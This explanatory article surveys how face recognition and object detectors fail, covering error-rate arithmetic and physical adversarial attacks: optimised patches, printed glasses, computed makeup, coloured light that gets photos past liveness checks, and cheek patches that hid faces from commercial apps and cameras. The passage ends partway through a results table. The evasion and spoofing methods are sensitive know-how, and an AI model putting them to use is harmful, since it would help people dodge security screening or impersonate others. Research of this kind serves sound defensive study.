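# Robustness failures of face recognition and object detection in security and transport

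## How do face recognition and object detection work, and what counts as a failure?

Face recognition software compares photographs of faces to determine whether they show the same person. Object detection software marks where things such as cars, people, road signs or guns appear in an image and labels each one. Phones, border gates and police forces use face recognition, while driving systems and many security cameras use object detection. Both run on neural networks, programs that learn their settings from many example images. Robustness is how well such a system stays accurate when its input differs from the data it was built and tested on, whether the difference is accidental or deliberate.

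Face recognition and object detection software both produce scores rather than yes-or-no answers, and a person has to decide what score is high enough for a match or a detection. Much of what counts as a failure depends on that choice.

### From a photograph to a match

Patrick Grother, a computer scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs public tests of face recognition, describes the usual steps in *Face Recognition* (2026). A camera takes a photograph. Software finds the face and aligns it, turning and scaling the picture so that the eyes, nose and mouth sit in standard places. A neural network converts the aligned face into a list of numbers, called an embedding or template. A second photograph, such as one in a passport, goes through the same steps. The software compares the two lists and produces a similarity score. If the score reaches a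 threshold, the system treats the two faces as the same person's.

Training adjusts the network until photographs of the same person give similar embeddings and photographs of different people give dissimilar ones. The numbers in an embedding do not correspond to readable features such as the width of a nose. A common way to measure similarity is to treat each embedding as a direction in space and take the cosine of the angle between the two. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula. If embeddings had two numbers each, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3), which are at right angles, would score 0.

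Some face recognition products use more than an ordinary photograph. According to Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology*, the iPhone projects thousands of invisible dots to build a depth map of the face, captures an infrared image, and turns both into a mathematical representation.

The owner of the system sets the threshold, and a score can be interpreted only if you know which software produced it. According to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), one developer's scores may run from 0 to 1 and another's from 300 to 10,000, and the scores should not be read as probabilities. Grother illustrates this with two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2025 algorithm from Paravision gave them a score of 0.4118, which was a strong match because fewer than one in two million pairs of different people score that high on that software. A 2014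 algorithm from NEC gave them a higher score, 0.562, but failed to match them because about one in 500 pairs of different people score that high on its scale.

Two error rates describe this kind of comparison. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between two different people that the system wrongly accepts as the same person. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between two images of the same person that the system wrongly rejects. Suppose testers compare a million pairs of photographs of different people, and ten pairs reach the threshold. The FMR is then one in 100,000. If they also compare 10,000 pairs of photographs of the same person, and 50 pairs score below the threshold, the FNMR is 0.5%. Raising the threshold would remove some of the ten false matches but reject more of the genuine pairs, and lowering it would do the reverse. A buyer therefore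 learns very little from a vendor who quotes only one of the two rates.

NIST's one-to-one test uses a default false match rate (FMR) of one in a million, the trade publication Biometric Update reported in March 2026. At that setting, an algorithm from the company Iris ID wrongly rejected about 1.1% of genuine comparisons between border photographs, ranking 112th among more than 350 submissions. Apple puts the chance that a random person could unlock someone else's phone at less than one in a million, though the chance is higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13. The phone requires a passcode after five failed attempts. Apple's own figure describes a random stranger picking up the phone and does not cover someone using a mask of the owner.

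### Why a search is harder than a check

Unlocking a phone or passing a border gate usually involves a one-to-one check, in which the system compares a live face with the one face it should match. A police search is one-to-many, so the software compares a photograph with every face in a database, which can hold millions. NIST treats the two as separate tasks with different consequences.

An invented example shows why. A police force has a photograph of a man who is not in its database of one million people. Its software has an FMR of one in a million, the strict setting just described. The chance that any one stranger in the database does not match him is 999,999 in a million. For the search to come back empty, every one of the million comparisons must go right, so that fraction has to be multiplied by itself a million times, which gives about 0.37. The other 63% of the time the search returns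 at least one false match, if the comparisons are independent. In general, for a database of N people,

chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

NIST uses the term "false positive identification rate" for the chance that a search for someone who isn't in the database returns at least one false match. If each comparison has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match and comparisons are independent, this rate is 9.5% for a database of 100,000 people and 63% for one million. With 12 million people, a false match is almost certain. Searches of the one-million-person database produce one false match on average, but some produce two or three, so 37% can produce none.

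When the chance of a false match is small, it is roughly N times the FMR. Grother applies this shortcut to a casino with a watchlist of 500 known cheats and the same FMR of one in a million. Each visitor has a one in 2,000 chance of a false match, so if 10,000 people walk in over a day, the system will falsely flag about five of them. The usual remedy is to raise the threshold. To cut the chance of a false match in the police search from 63% to one in a thousand, the force would need an FMR of about one in a billion, and more searches would then fail to find people who are in the database.

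The formula does not fit every search algorithm. NIST's 2022 note *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* cautions that a significant minority do not work as N separate comparisons. Some of these hold the false positive rate roughly constant as the database grows, so their rate has to be measured in a search test.

The other weak point is the assumption that the FMR is the same for everybody. Grother gives results for a 2023 algorithm from the company Innovatrics, at a threshold with a nominal FMR of about one in 33,000. The measured rate was about one in 16,000 among Polish men aged 20 to 35, and about one in 72 among Nigerian women over 65. At that last rate, the formula gives a database of just 72 such women roughly the same 63% chance of at least one false match as the database of a million people above.

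In many police searches, the software returns a fixed number of candidates, such as the eight with the highest scores, instead of applying a threshold. A human examiner then reviews them. If the person in the photograph is not in the database, all eight are wrong. Grother describes the algorithm's false alarm rate in this mode as 100%, so only the examiner can reject the false matches.

### Boxes, confidence and tracks

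An object detector's output is harder to grade because it includes both what an object is and where it is. For each image, the software predicts a large number of rectangles, called bounding boxes, each with a class label such as "stop sign" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. It then uses a confidence threshold to discard most of the boxes and removes duplicates around the same object, as *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) describes.

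Testers grade the remaining boxes by comparing each one with a box that marks the object's true position. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* (2025) applies it to security screening, and *Cognitive-YOLO* (2025) uses it to sort predictions into hits, false alarms and misses. A common threshold for a hit is 0.5. If the true box is 100 pixels square, a prediction of the same size that sits 25 pixels to one side has an IoU of 7,500/12,500, or 0.6, and counts as a hit. At 50 pixels to one side, the IoU is 5,000/15,000, about 0.33. The prediction then counts as a false alarm and, unless another box fits better, the object also counts as a miss, even though the detector responded to something real. This difference would not matter to a guard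 who only wants to know whether there is a gun in the picture, but it might matter a great deal in software that estimates a pedestrian's position from the box.

Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Researchers mostly report average precision, which summarises the two across all confidence thresholds. A commercial product runs at one threshold, where its precision or recall can be poor even if its average precision is high.

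Security products also have to turn a detector's boxes into a decision about whether to sound an alarm. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) compares several rules for this. One uses the highest confidence in the image. Another multiplies together the chances that each of the top three boxes is wrong and subtracts the result from 1, so that several weak boxes can produce a high score. For three boxes at 0.3 each, the first rule gives 0.3 and the second gives about 0.66. With the alarm set at 0.5, only the second rule triggers it, even though the detector's output is the same.

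Vehicles detect objects in video, and a tracker links the detections from frame to frame to estimate how each object moves. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) examines systems that start a track only after detecting an object in a set number of consecutive frames. They delete the track only after the object has been missing continuously for some time, so an error in a single frame has little effect.

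### Three causes of failure

Some failures are caused by an attacker, who computes a pattern that pushes the network toward a wrong output and puts it on a sticker, a pair of glasses or a road sign. The altered input is called an adversarial example. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022) separates digital attacks, which change pixels after the camera has captured the image, from physical attacks, which change the object or the light reaching the lens. Physical attacks are harder to carry out because distance, angle, lighting and the camera all distort the pattern, but they require no access to the system's internal data. An attacker facing a face recognition system may try to avoid being recognised as themselves (dodging) or to be recognised as a particular other person (impersonation). A hiding attack makes an object detector miss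 a real object, and an appearing attack makes it report one that is not there.

A presentation attack is a different problem, in which somebody shows the camera a photo, a screen or a mask. The matching software may still be working as its developers intended, because a good photograph of a phone's owner gives an embedding close to the owner's. The attack succeeds because presentation attack detection (PAD), the software or hardware that tries to tell a live face from a fake one, failed or was never installed. Grother points out that images of faces are easy to get from social media, company websites or the street, while a usable fingerprint or iris image takes some effort. A morph is one face image blended from two people so that both can match it. Here the problem starts earlier, when a passport office accepts the blended photograph, and two people can then travel on one document.

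The remaining cause is ordinary degradation: blur, glare, darkness, fog, a turned head, or a face only a few pixels wide. Grother uses the term "capture envelope" for the range of conditions within which face recognition should work. A poor image often causes a miss, but it can also cause a false match. Grother shows a face of 32 by 24 pixels getting a high score against a different person, and both error rates rising as the head turns away from the camera.

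Face recognition now works on a much wider range of photographs than it used to. In a 2026 demonstration, Grother placed a 2004 portrait of himself in a database with photographs of 12 million other people. Current algorithms ranked the portrait first, with a high score, when searching with some other photographs of him, including one in shadow and one in full profile. Searches with others still failed. Because the demonstration tested photographs of only one man, it shows what is possible but doesn't provide an error rate.

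### What the attacker knew, and what the tester measured

How much a reported attack means for a product in use depends partly on what the attacker knew. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the inner workings of the model and can tune a pattern against them. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that knowledge and can at most submit images and observe the results. Black-box attackers often design a pattern on a model they do have and hope it also works on the target, which is called transfer. The vocabulary is not quite settled, and *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) lists transfer under a separate "grey-box" heading. A white-box success on a freely available model proves that the weakness exists, but it is weak evidence about a commercial system whose model the attacker has never seen.

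Failures also differ in where testers measure them. A component-level test covers only the vision model, while a system-level test covers what the whole product or vehicle does. For faces, Wang and colleagues describe laboratory studies in which researchers photograph a volunteer wearing the altered glasses or sticker and feed the picture to an open model or a commercial online service. In fewer studies, researchers try to unlock an actual phone, which uses its own camera and any other checks the maker has built in.

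The gap matters most for vehicles, because they track objects across frames. Suppose a tracker drops an object after 60 frames without a detection, which is two seconds at 30 frames a second. If frames were independent, an attack that hides a stop sign in 98% of frames would hide it for a given run of 60 frames only about 30% of the time. Real frames are not independent, so the exact figure would differ, but *SoK* (2022), a review of research on attacks against driving software, similarly cites a component-level success rate of up to 98% that could still fail to affect tracking. The same review found that only 25.4% of studies had tested at system level, and only 7.4% of studies on camera object detection had done so. *Adversarial Tracking* (2026) still argues for testing at the tracking level, because the tracker may reject inconsistent detections.

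Tracking doesn't guarantee safety either. In *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019), attacks covering three consecutive frames succeeded at most 25% of the time if they targeted only the detector, but nearly every time if they were designed around the tracker.

### What each error costs

Whether an error rate is acceptable depends on the use, even when the rate is well measured. A person whose phone does not recognise them can try again, whereas a false match in a police search can make a stranger a suspect. Sometimes the person in front of the camera benefits from the error. NIST gives the example of someone who is refused a visa and applies again under a new name. If the search fails to match them to the earlier application, they get the visa and the country bears the risk. In the face recognition rows below, a miss is a failure to match the right person and a false alarm is a match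 with the wrong one.

| Use | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Border gate | A genuine traveller tries again or queues for an officer | An impostor enters on someone else's passport |
| Payment | The customer types a passcode or uses a card | A stranger spends the account holder's money |
| Police search | Investigators lose a lead, and a guilty person may stay free | An innocent person comes under investigation or arrest |
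| Driver assistance | No warning or braking; the driver has to notice in time | Sudden needless braking, with a risk of a crash from behind; drivers may switch the system off |
| Driverless taxi | The car may hit something, with no driver to step in | The car brakes or stops for nothing and may block traffic |
| Weapon detection | An armed person gets past with no alert | Guards or armed police confront someone harmless; staff start to ignore alerts |

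## How can a printed pattern change what a vision model sees?

A vision model's output depends on thousands of pixels. An attacker who knows how each pixel affects that output can choose many small changes that all shift it in the same direction, and together these can change the model's answer.

### Small changes that add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains the effect with a linear model, which multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, with brightness from 0 for black to 1 for white, and every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. An attacker brightens each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01, or 1% of the brightness range, and darkens each pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change raises the score by 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.001,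 so all 10,000 together raise it by 10. If the model turns its score into a probability with the standard logistic function, a rise from −5 to 5 takes the probability from 0.7% to 99.3%.

In general,

largest change in score = ε × m × n

where ε (epsilon) is the change allowed per pixel, m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of pixels. With more pixels, the attacker can move the score further without making any single change more visible. The changes have to be coordinated, though. If the attacker brightened or darkened each pixel at random, most of the effects would cancel out and the score would typically move by only about 0.1. Random camera noise of the same size is mostly harmless for the same reason.

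Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. They changed the value of each pixel by 0.25, and the model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. The change is easy to see, but a person can still read the digits.

A deep neural network is not linear, but an attacker can use its gradient as they would use a linear model's weights. The gradient measures, for each pixel, how much the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. A white-box attacker can compute the gradient, shift every pixel in the direction that pushes the output toward an error, and repeat.

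Researchers disagree about whether this arithmetic explains why deep networks fail. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks behave almost linearly around any image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and contradicted it, finding that a network's output bends more often on the way to an adversarial example than in a random direction. Guesmi and colleagues list linearity as one of three candidate explanations and report no consensus. The attack works either way, because the attacker only needs a direction that makes the output worse.

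### From a whole image to a patch

An attacker has much less control over how a model sees a physical object than over a digital image. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017) lists several obstacles to altering a road sign: distance, angle and light vary, the attacker can't change the background, cameras may not register very faint changes, and printers reproduce colours imperfectly.

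*Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) introduced one solution, a printed patch that anyone could place in a scene. The attacker changes only a small area of the image but can change it by any amount. In the linear example, a patch covering 4% of the image has 400 pixels, and shifting each of them by 0.25 also moves the score by 10. The patch is visible, but Brown and colleagues point out that many systems run without a person checking each image, and that someone who noticed the patch might take it for art.

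In one demonstration, a classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. After researchers put a printed patch beside the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. They had designed the patch using the internals of that classifier and four others. In separate digital tests, a picture of a real toaster was far less effective than the patch, so adding a second object to the scene doesn't by itself explain the result.

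That classifier had to give the whole photograph one label, so a conspicuous patch could outweigh everything else in it. An object detector can report the banana and the toaster separately. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) hid people from a detector with a patch designed to lower its confidence that any object was present. When they added the patch digitally to test photographs, the detector found only 26% of the people it had found before. With a patch of random noise, it still found 87%, so covering part of the body explains only a small share of the effect.

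### Designing for many views

A pattern designed for one photograph often stops working when the camera moves. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, addressed this by choosing the pattern that works best on average over many simulated views, a method they named expectation over transformation. Later work on patches usually combines it with two penalties. Notation varies, but the general form is

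p̂ = the pattern p that minimises E[ L( f( A(p, x, t) ) ) ] + α·TV(p) + β·NPS(p)

- p is the pattern, a grid of coloured pixels, and p̂ is the finished design.
- x is a photograph of a scene, drawn at random from a collection.
- t is a set of viewing conditions, such as distance, angle and brightness, drawn at random from a chosen range.
- A(p, x, t) is the photograph with the pattern added as it would look under those conditions.
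- f is the vision model, and f(…) is its output for that photograph.
- L is the loss, a number that gets smaller as the output gets closer to what the attacker wants. For a hiding attack it can be the detector's highest confidence that an object is present.
- E is the average over all the photographs and viewing conditions.
- TV (total variation) is the penalty for noisy patterns, and NPS (non-printability score) is the penalty for unprintable colours.
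- α and β set how much the two penalties count.

The pattern with the lowest average loss may not be the best one from a particular position. Suppose pattern A has a loss of 0.1 from the front and 0.9 from the side, while pattern B has 0.3 and 0.4. If both views are equally likely, A averages 0.5 and B averages 0.35, so the method picks B even though A works better from the front.

Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

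TV(p) = Σ √[ (p(i,j) − p(i+1,j))² + (p(i,j) − p(i,j+1))² ]

where p(i,j) is the pixel in row i and column j. A plain area scores zero and a fine checkerboard scores very high. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision*, give the reason for the penalty: cameras are unlikely to capture extreme differences between adjacent pixels accurately. The non-printability score, in the version used by Thys and colleagues, adds up how far each pixel's colour is from the nearest colour a printer can produce:

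NPS(p) = Σ min |p(i,j) − c|

where c ranges over the printable colours.

Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a pattern designed to make a classifier label it a rifle. In 100 photographs from different viewpoints, the classifier labelled it a rifle in 82, gave another wrong label in 16 and correctly labelled it a turtle in two. A baseball designed to pass as an espresso did so in 59 of 100 photographs. The researchers had full access to the classifier. They also found that making a pattern work across a wider range of viewing conditions generally requires a more visible change to the object.

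The method prepares a pattern only for the conditions its designer included. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* argues that computer-generated variations can miss real physical effects, so its method also uses photographs of real signs taken at different distances and angles and in different light.

In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) measured how much each technique contributes by placing patterns in 3D reconstructions of real scenes. Patterns designed without expectation over transformation almost never worked away from the original view. Simulating changes in position and perspective made the biggest difference, while simulating only blur or camera noise had almost no effect. The two penalties barely changed the range of views in which a pattern worked. The comparison used no printed patterns, so it can't show whether the colour penalty helps with real ink.

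### Why a pattern may fail on another model

Black-box attackers often rely on transfer, which Goodfellow and colleagues attributed to networks learning similar weights when they are trained on similar data for the same task. In the linear example, a second model might have weights of the same size whose signs match the first model's for only 75% of the pixels. The pattern would then raise the score by 7.5 and lower it by 2.5, for a net change of 5 instead of 10. If the signs matched for half the pixels, the net change would be zero.

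Their evidence came from handwritten digits. When a deep network and a simple, nearly linear classifier both misread an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the deep network and a much less linear classifier. They acknowledged that their account does not explain every error that transfers.

In tests, patches made to fool one object detector have partly worked on others. For *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026), Zhu, Zhou and colleagues digitally added patches to a standard set of photographs and ran the detectors YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN and SSD on them. The table gives each detector's average precision across all object classes, in percent, so a lower number means a more effective patch.

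| Patch designed on | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain grey patch) | 58.9 | 47.0 | 56.9 |
| YOLOv5 | 25.2 | 33.6 | 37.5 |
| YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN | 23.6 | 29.3 | 32.1 |
| YOLOv5 and SSD | 33.1 | 33.9 | 21.0 |

The patch designed on YOLOv5 alone lowered that detector's score by about 34 points compared with the grey patch, but it lowered SSD's by only 19 and Faster R-CNN's by 13. The last two rows use the same design method with different pairs of detectors. SSD scored 21.0 when the designers had access to it and 32.1 when they did not. Designing a patch on several models helps an attacker, but an attacker who knows the target still has much of the advantage.

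A patch can also depend on what a particular model has learned. One patch that Thys and colleagues made came to resemble a teddy bear, because their detector could confuse the category "teddy bear" with "person". They note that such a patch works less well on a model that has never learned the category. Even their best design did not work well on detectors with a completely different structure.

A white-box success rate usually overstates the danger to a closed product, because the attacker doesn't know which model the product runs, how it resizes and crops the image, or where the maker has set the threshold. Brown and colleagues tried their patch on another company's image recognition app and saw some transfer, but only when the patch filled a large part of the picture.

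*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* justifies white-box testing by arguing that an attacker could closely approximate a vehicle's model, and that defences should be built against a capable opponent. This is a good reason to use white-box results when designing a defence, but not when estimating the risk to a particular product.

### Distance, angle and light

Even when an attacker has full knowledge of the model, a printed patch's success varies widely with the camera's position. Yuan and Zhang attached printed patches to seven objects, including three road signs, a laptop and a book, and took an average of about 305 photographs of each scene. They tested the patches on the same classifier they had used to design them. The overall success rate was 45%, counting only cases where the classifier gave the label they had chosen.

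| Distance | Under 15° | 15° to 45° | Over 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 63% | 30% | 0.2% |
| 1 to 3 m | 61% | 49% | 67% |
| Over 3 m | 25% | 20% | Not reported |

Beyond three metres, the attack worked only a quarter of the time, even when the camera was nearly head-on. The 67% at medium distance and a steep angle doesn't fit the general decline. Each cell combines photographs of different objects, which may explain some of this exception. A car at 50 km/h covers three metres in about a fifth of a second, so high success rates at close range are little evidence of how the attack would affect a driving system that has to read a sign from much farther away.

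Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, explain why distance weakens a patch. A patch looks smaller from farther away, so each camera pixel averages the colours of a larger piece of it. A patch that is 100 pixels wide at one metre is about 10 pixels wide at ten metres, so each pixel covers what used to be a block of 100 pixels. If half of that block raised the score by being bright and the other half by being dark, the average is grey and the effect disappears. Bagley and colleagues therefore designed patches from larger areas of uniform colour, which lose less when they shrink.

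Other recent tests also found that printed patches have less effect at a distance. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), a detector's average precision against a printed patch rose from 60% at close range to 85% at nine metres. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports the strongest effect at 1 to 1.5 metres, with 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle.

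The effect of viewing angle depends heavily on the patch's design. *AngleRoCL* (2025) tested patches from −70° to 70° on five detectors in three real settings. Patches designed to work from many angles had average success rates of 55% to 69%, depending on the setting, while a traditional design failed completely in all three.

There is less evidence on lighting. Yuan and Zhang did not vary it. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* tested road signs in both indoor and outdoor light but did not control the lighting, so its results can't separate the effect of lighting from those of distance and angle.

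### What simulators add and leave out

Comparing attacks fairly outdoors is difficult because the sun moves and nobody can put the camera back in exactly the same place. In *PADetBench*, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) used the driving simulator CARLA to test 23 published attacks against 48 detectors, in more than 8,000 evaluations. The simulator repeats the same scene with the same weather, sun position and camera angle for every attack. It also runs each scene with an unaltered object and with random noise, which shows how many misses would have happened without an attack. A test on this scale would be very slow and expensive outdoors.

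Simulator tests, however, leave out the losses from real printing and only approximate how real surfaces and cameras behave. The simulated streets may also differ from the place where someone would use the attack. Yuan and Zhang tried to reduce this difference by photographing a real scene from many sides, building a 3D model of it and attaching the pattern to an object in the model. They then checked the results against their photographs of printed patches.

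Yuan and Zhang also checked a common shortcut, in which software warps a flat picture of the patch and pastes it onto the image. At distances under one metre and angles beyond 45°, the shortcut predicted a success rate of 60%, while the 3D model predicted zero and the real rate was 0.2%. Over all views, the 3D model's average was within one percentage point of the real one, but partly because its errors cancelled out. For nearly head-on views beyond three metres, it predicted 42% when the real rate was 25%. They therefore limited their main conclusions to shorter distances.

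Their reconstructions still leave out changing light, weather, motion blur and reflections from the patch. Bagley and colleagues instead used a real camera, and showed patches on a screen beside life-size cardboard figures so that they could repeat each position exactly. A screen emits its own light and needs no ink, so the results may not carry over to printed paper or cloth. All of these studies tested individual components rather than complete systems.

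## How have glasses, makeup and light fooled face recognition?

Before anyone computed patterns to fool face recognition, people tried to hide from it by evading face detection, because software can't match a face it hasn't found. The artist Adam Harvey designed makeup and hairstyles after studying how a widely used detector worked. Others built glasses with near-infrared lights, which a camera registers but people can't see. Both methods made the wearer conspicuous. In 2016, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues tried to fool the matching step instead, in *Accessorize to a Crime*, with printed glasses that a bystander might take for ordinary ones.

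Many similar studies followed. Wang and colleagues collected 40 papers on physical attacks against face recognition from 2016 to 2024. They cite 26 for laboratory tests and only four for tests on a complete phone or app. A study's relevance to a system in use depends largely on whether live people stood in front of the camera, whether the system had a liveness check (presentation attack detection, or PAD), and whether the target was a product on sale.

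### Printed glasses

Sharif and colleagues attached printed, coloured patterns to the front of glasses frames. The frames covered about 6.5% of the pixels in the aligned face image. They had full access to the target model and computed each pattern from photographs of its intended wearer, using the kind of optimisation described in the previous section.

The team attacked three neural networks. Other researchers had built the largest, which recognised 2,622 celebrities, and the team used it only for digital tests. They derived two smaller models from it, one recognising ten people and the other 143, including the people who would wear the glasses. Both assigned each face a name from a fixed list, whereas most current systems compare two embeddings.

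Only three people wore the glasses, all of them authors. They stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without outside windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly. The team took 30 to 50 photographs of each person in each pair of glasses. The table gives the share of photographs in which the attack worked. For the last column, an attack counted as successful only if the model's confidence also passed a threshold.

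| Wearer | Names the model knew | Dodging | Impersonation target | Impersonation | Impersonation with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 41 | 10 | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.9% | 48.5% |
| Man, 41 | 143 | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 24 | 10 | 97.2% | The 24-year-old man | 88.0% | 75.0% |
| Woman, 24 | 143 | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.2% | 0% |
| Man, 24 | 10 | 80.0% | Clive Owen | 16.1% | 0% |
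| Man, 24 | 143 | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

Dodging worked for everyone, but the success of impersonation depended heavily on who was imitating whom. The threshold stopped two of the six impersonations completely and nearly halved the success rate of another, but it also made each model reject about 8% of genuine photographs.

The younger man's results against the ten-name model come from larger frames, which covered 10% of the image. With the standard frames, he did not dodge the model in any photograph. The researchers suspected that the model had learned to associate glasses with him, because he was the only person wearing them in its training photographs. Such a coincidence can have a large effect on a model that recognizes only ten people, which is one reason not to treat the percentages as rates for face recognition in general.

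The team also attacked a commercial service, Face++, without knowing its inner workings. They trained it on the same ten people and sent it digitally altered portraits. All four impersonation attempts succeeded, after an average of 25 to 134 queries each, and randomly coloured glasses were enough to avoid recognition in several images. But nobody wore these glasses in front of a camera. The study also included no liveness check, and the researchers did not test whether bystanders found the glasses suspicious.

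### Makeup in a corridor

Airport officers may ask travellers to take off glasses or hats. Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup*, gave this as a reason to try makeup in everyday colours. They used one open model, FaceNet, to find the parts of a person's face that mattered most for recognition. They added digital makeup there until FaceNet no longer recognised the person, and a makeup artist then copied the result onto the real face. The target was a different open model, trained with a method called ArcFace, so the attack had to transfer from one model to the other.

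Ten men and ten women aged 20 to 28 walked down a corridor past two cameras, once without makeup, once with the computed makeup and once with random makeup of similar or greater intensity. The figures are shares of the video frames in which the software had found a face.

| | No makeup | Random makeup | Computed makeup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 42.61% | 31.69% | 0.90% |
| Men | 52.53% | 35.78% | 1.53% |
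| All | 47.57% | 33.73% | 1.22% |

Even without makeup, the system failed to recognise people in more than half of the frames, but it needed only seven recognised frames to raise an alert. At the average rates, it would recognise a person in about 48 of 100 frames of their face without makeup, 34 with random makeup and one with the computed makeup, so only the computed makeup would prevent an alert.

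The random makeup control shows that the amount of makeup explains only a small part of the effect. But the effect of random makeup varied widely between people. It cut recognition from 34.7% of frames to 4.4% for one woman, and only from 66.2% to 65.0% for one man.

This is better evidence than the glasses study because it involved more people, moving subjects and a target model that the attackers had not used to design the makeup. However, it covered only one corridor and one open model, and a professional applied the makeup. Guetta and colleagues describe no liveness check, but one might not have helped, since the makeup was worn by a live person.

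### Infrared and coloured light

Light can change how a face appears on camera without anything being attached to the face, and infrared light can do this without bystanders seeing it. Wang and colleagues cite three studies that used infrared light against face recognition, but none is among the four they list as testing a complete phone or app. There is therefore little evidence about how infrared light would work against a product.

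Coloured light has been tested more fully in a different kind of attack. Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, lit printed photographs of faces with a coloured lamp. Each photograph showed the person the attacker wanted to impersonate, so the matching software was supposed to find a match. The light was meant to get the print past the PAD model, which should have rejected it as fake.

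The researchers photographed the prints with an iPhone and ran the pictures through an open PAD model, an image quality check and a matching model. The test did not involve the iPhone's own face unlock. In ordinary light, 7% of the prints passed as live faces. Under coloured light, with the best arrangement of lamp and camera, 96% passed, and the overall success rate against all three stages was 88%.

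The attack succeeded far less often against commercial software. Cao and colleagues took 500 photographs under randomly coloured light and tried them on PAD models from two unnamed companies. One model accepted 10.6% as live and the other 3.2%. The researchers point to requirements that their laboratory model lacked, such as that a photograph include the area around the face, where the edges of the paper could show. One product was also very sensitive to unusual lighting. The team could not tune the colours to either product, so a persistent attacker might do better.

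Even a 3.2% success rate could be a problem if a system allowed many attempts. Five independent attempts would give an attacker a 15% chance of getting past the more resistant model and a 43% chance of getting past the other. Repeated attempts with the same print are probably not independent, so these figures are only a rough guide.

The same team surveyed 40 people who worked in industry about the danger of different attacks. Of these, 78% thought that visible attacks, such as patches and coloured light, were more harmful in practice than the invisible attacks academic researchers often try to create, and 98% thought visible attacks were easier to carry out. The respondents cared most about whether the equipment was cheap and whether an ordinary person could learn the method quickly. Half said that customers had already reported problems with visible attacks.

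The reasoning is sensible, particularly for an unattended door, but the survey is weak evidence. The researchers recruited anonymous participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and showed them descriptions and success rates of the attacks, including the team's own. The report that 96% of respondents rated coloured light the easiest attack to carry out also looks wrong, because no whole number of people out of 40 gives 96%.

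### Hiding the face altogether

Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Got My "Invisibility" Patch*, revisited the idea of defeating face detection. Sharif and colleagues had hidden 19 of 20 digital portraits from an earlier detector but had not tried this with real faces. The 2025 team used three public detectors to design printed cheek patches meant to draw the software's attention away from the face, and tested them with 17 people.

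The success rates were measured on research software. On two open detectors that the team had not used to design the patches, the patches had a 97.5% success rate with the camera 60 cm away. The researchers took 200 photographs at each distance, in varied light and from varied angles. Smaller patches were much less effective. Results against six newer detectors depended on the model and the light. Two of the six partly resisted the patches in bright light but not in the dark.

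The team also tested commercial products: the camera apps of four phones and a Windows laptop, a photo editor, the payment app Alipay and a surveillance camera with a temperature sensor. In the published pictures, each product detects a face with no patch or a random one but misses it when the person wears the computed patch. Ma and colleagues describe these results as consistent but don't give a success rate for each product, so the pictures show that the failure can happen in real products but not how often it does.

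These products also differ in how useful the failure is to an attacker. Alipay normally asks the user to blink to show that they are a live person. With the patch on, the app reported that it had found no face, so the wearer never reached this check and could not have paid. The failure was more useful on the surveillance camera, because the person walked past without the camera registering a face, and the temperature sensor stopped working as well. A guard would probably notice the patches, but the researchers say they were mainly concerned with unattended cameras.

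### Phone screens and face paint

In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) showed the pattern on a phone that the user held in front of part of the face, which avoided the colour errors of printing. They designed the patterns on three open models and tested them on a commercial face recognition camera whose inner workings they did not know.

Five volunteers each tried five personal patches per method, five times per patch, for 125 trials per method. An attack succeeded if the camera failed to identify the volunteer correctly.

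| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Two earlier methods | 24% each |
| A third earlier method | 28% |
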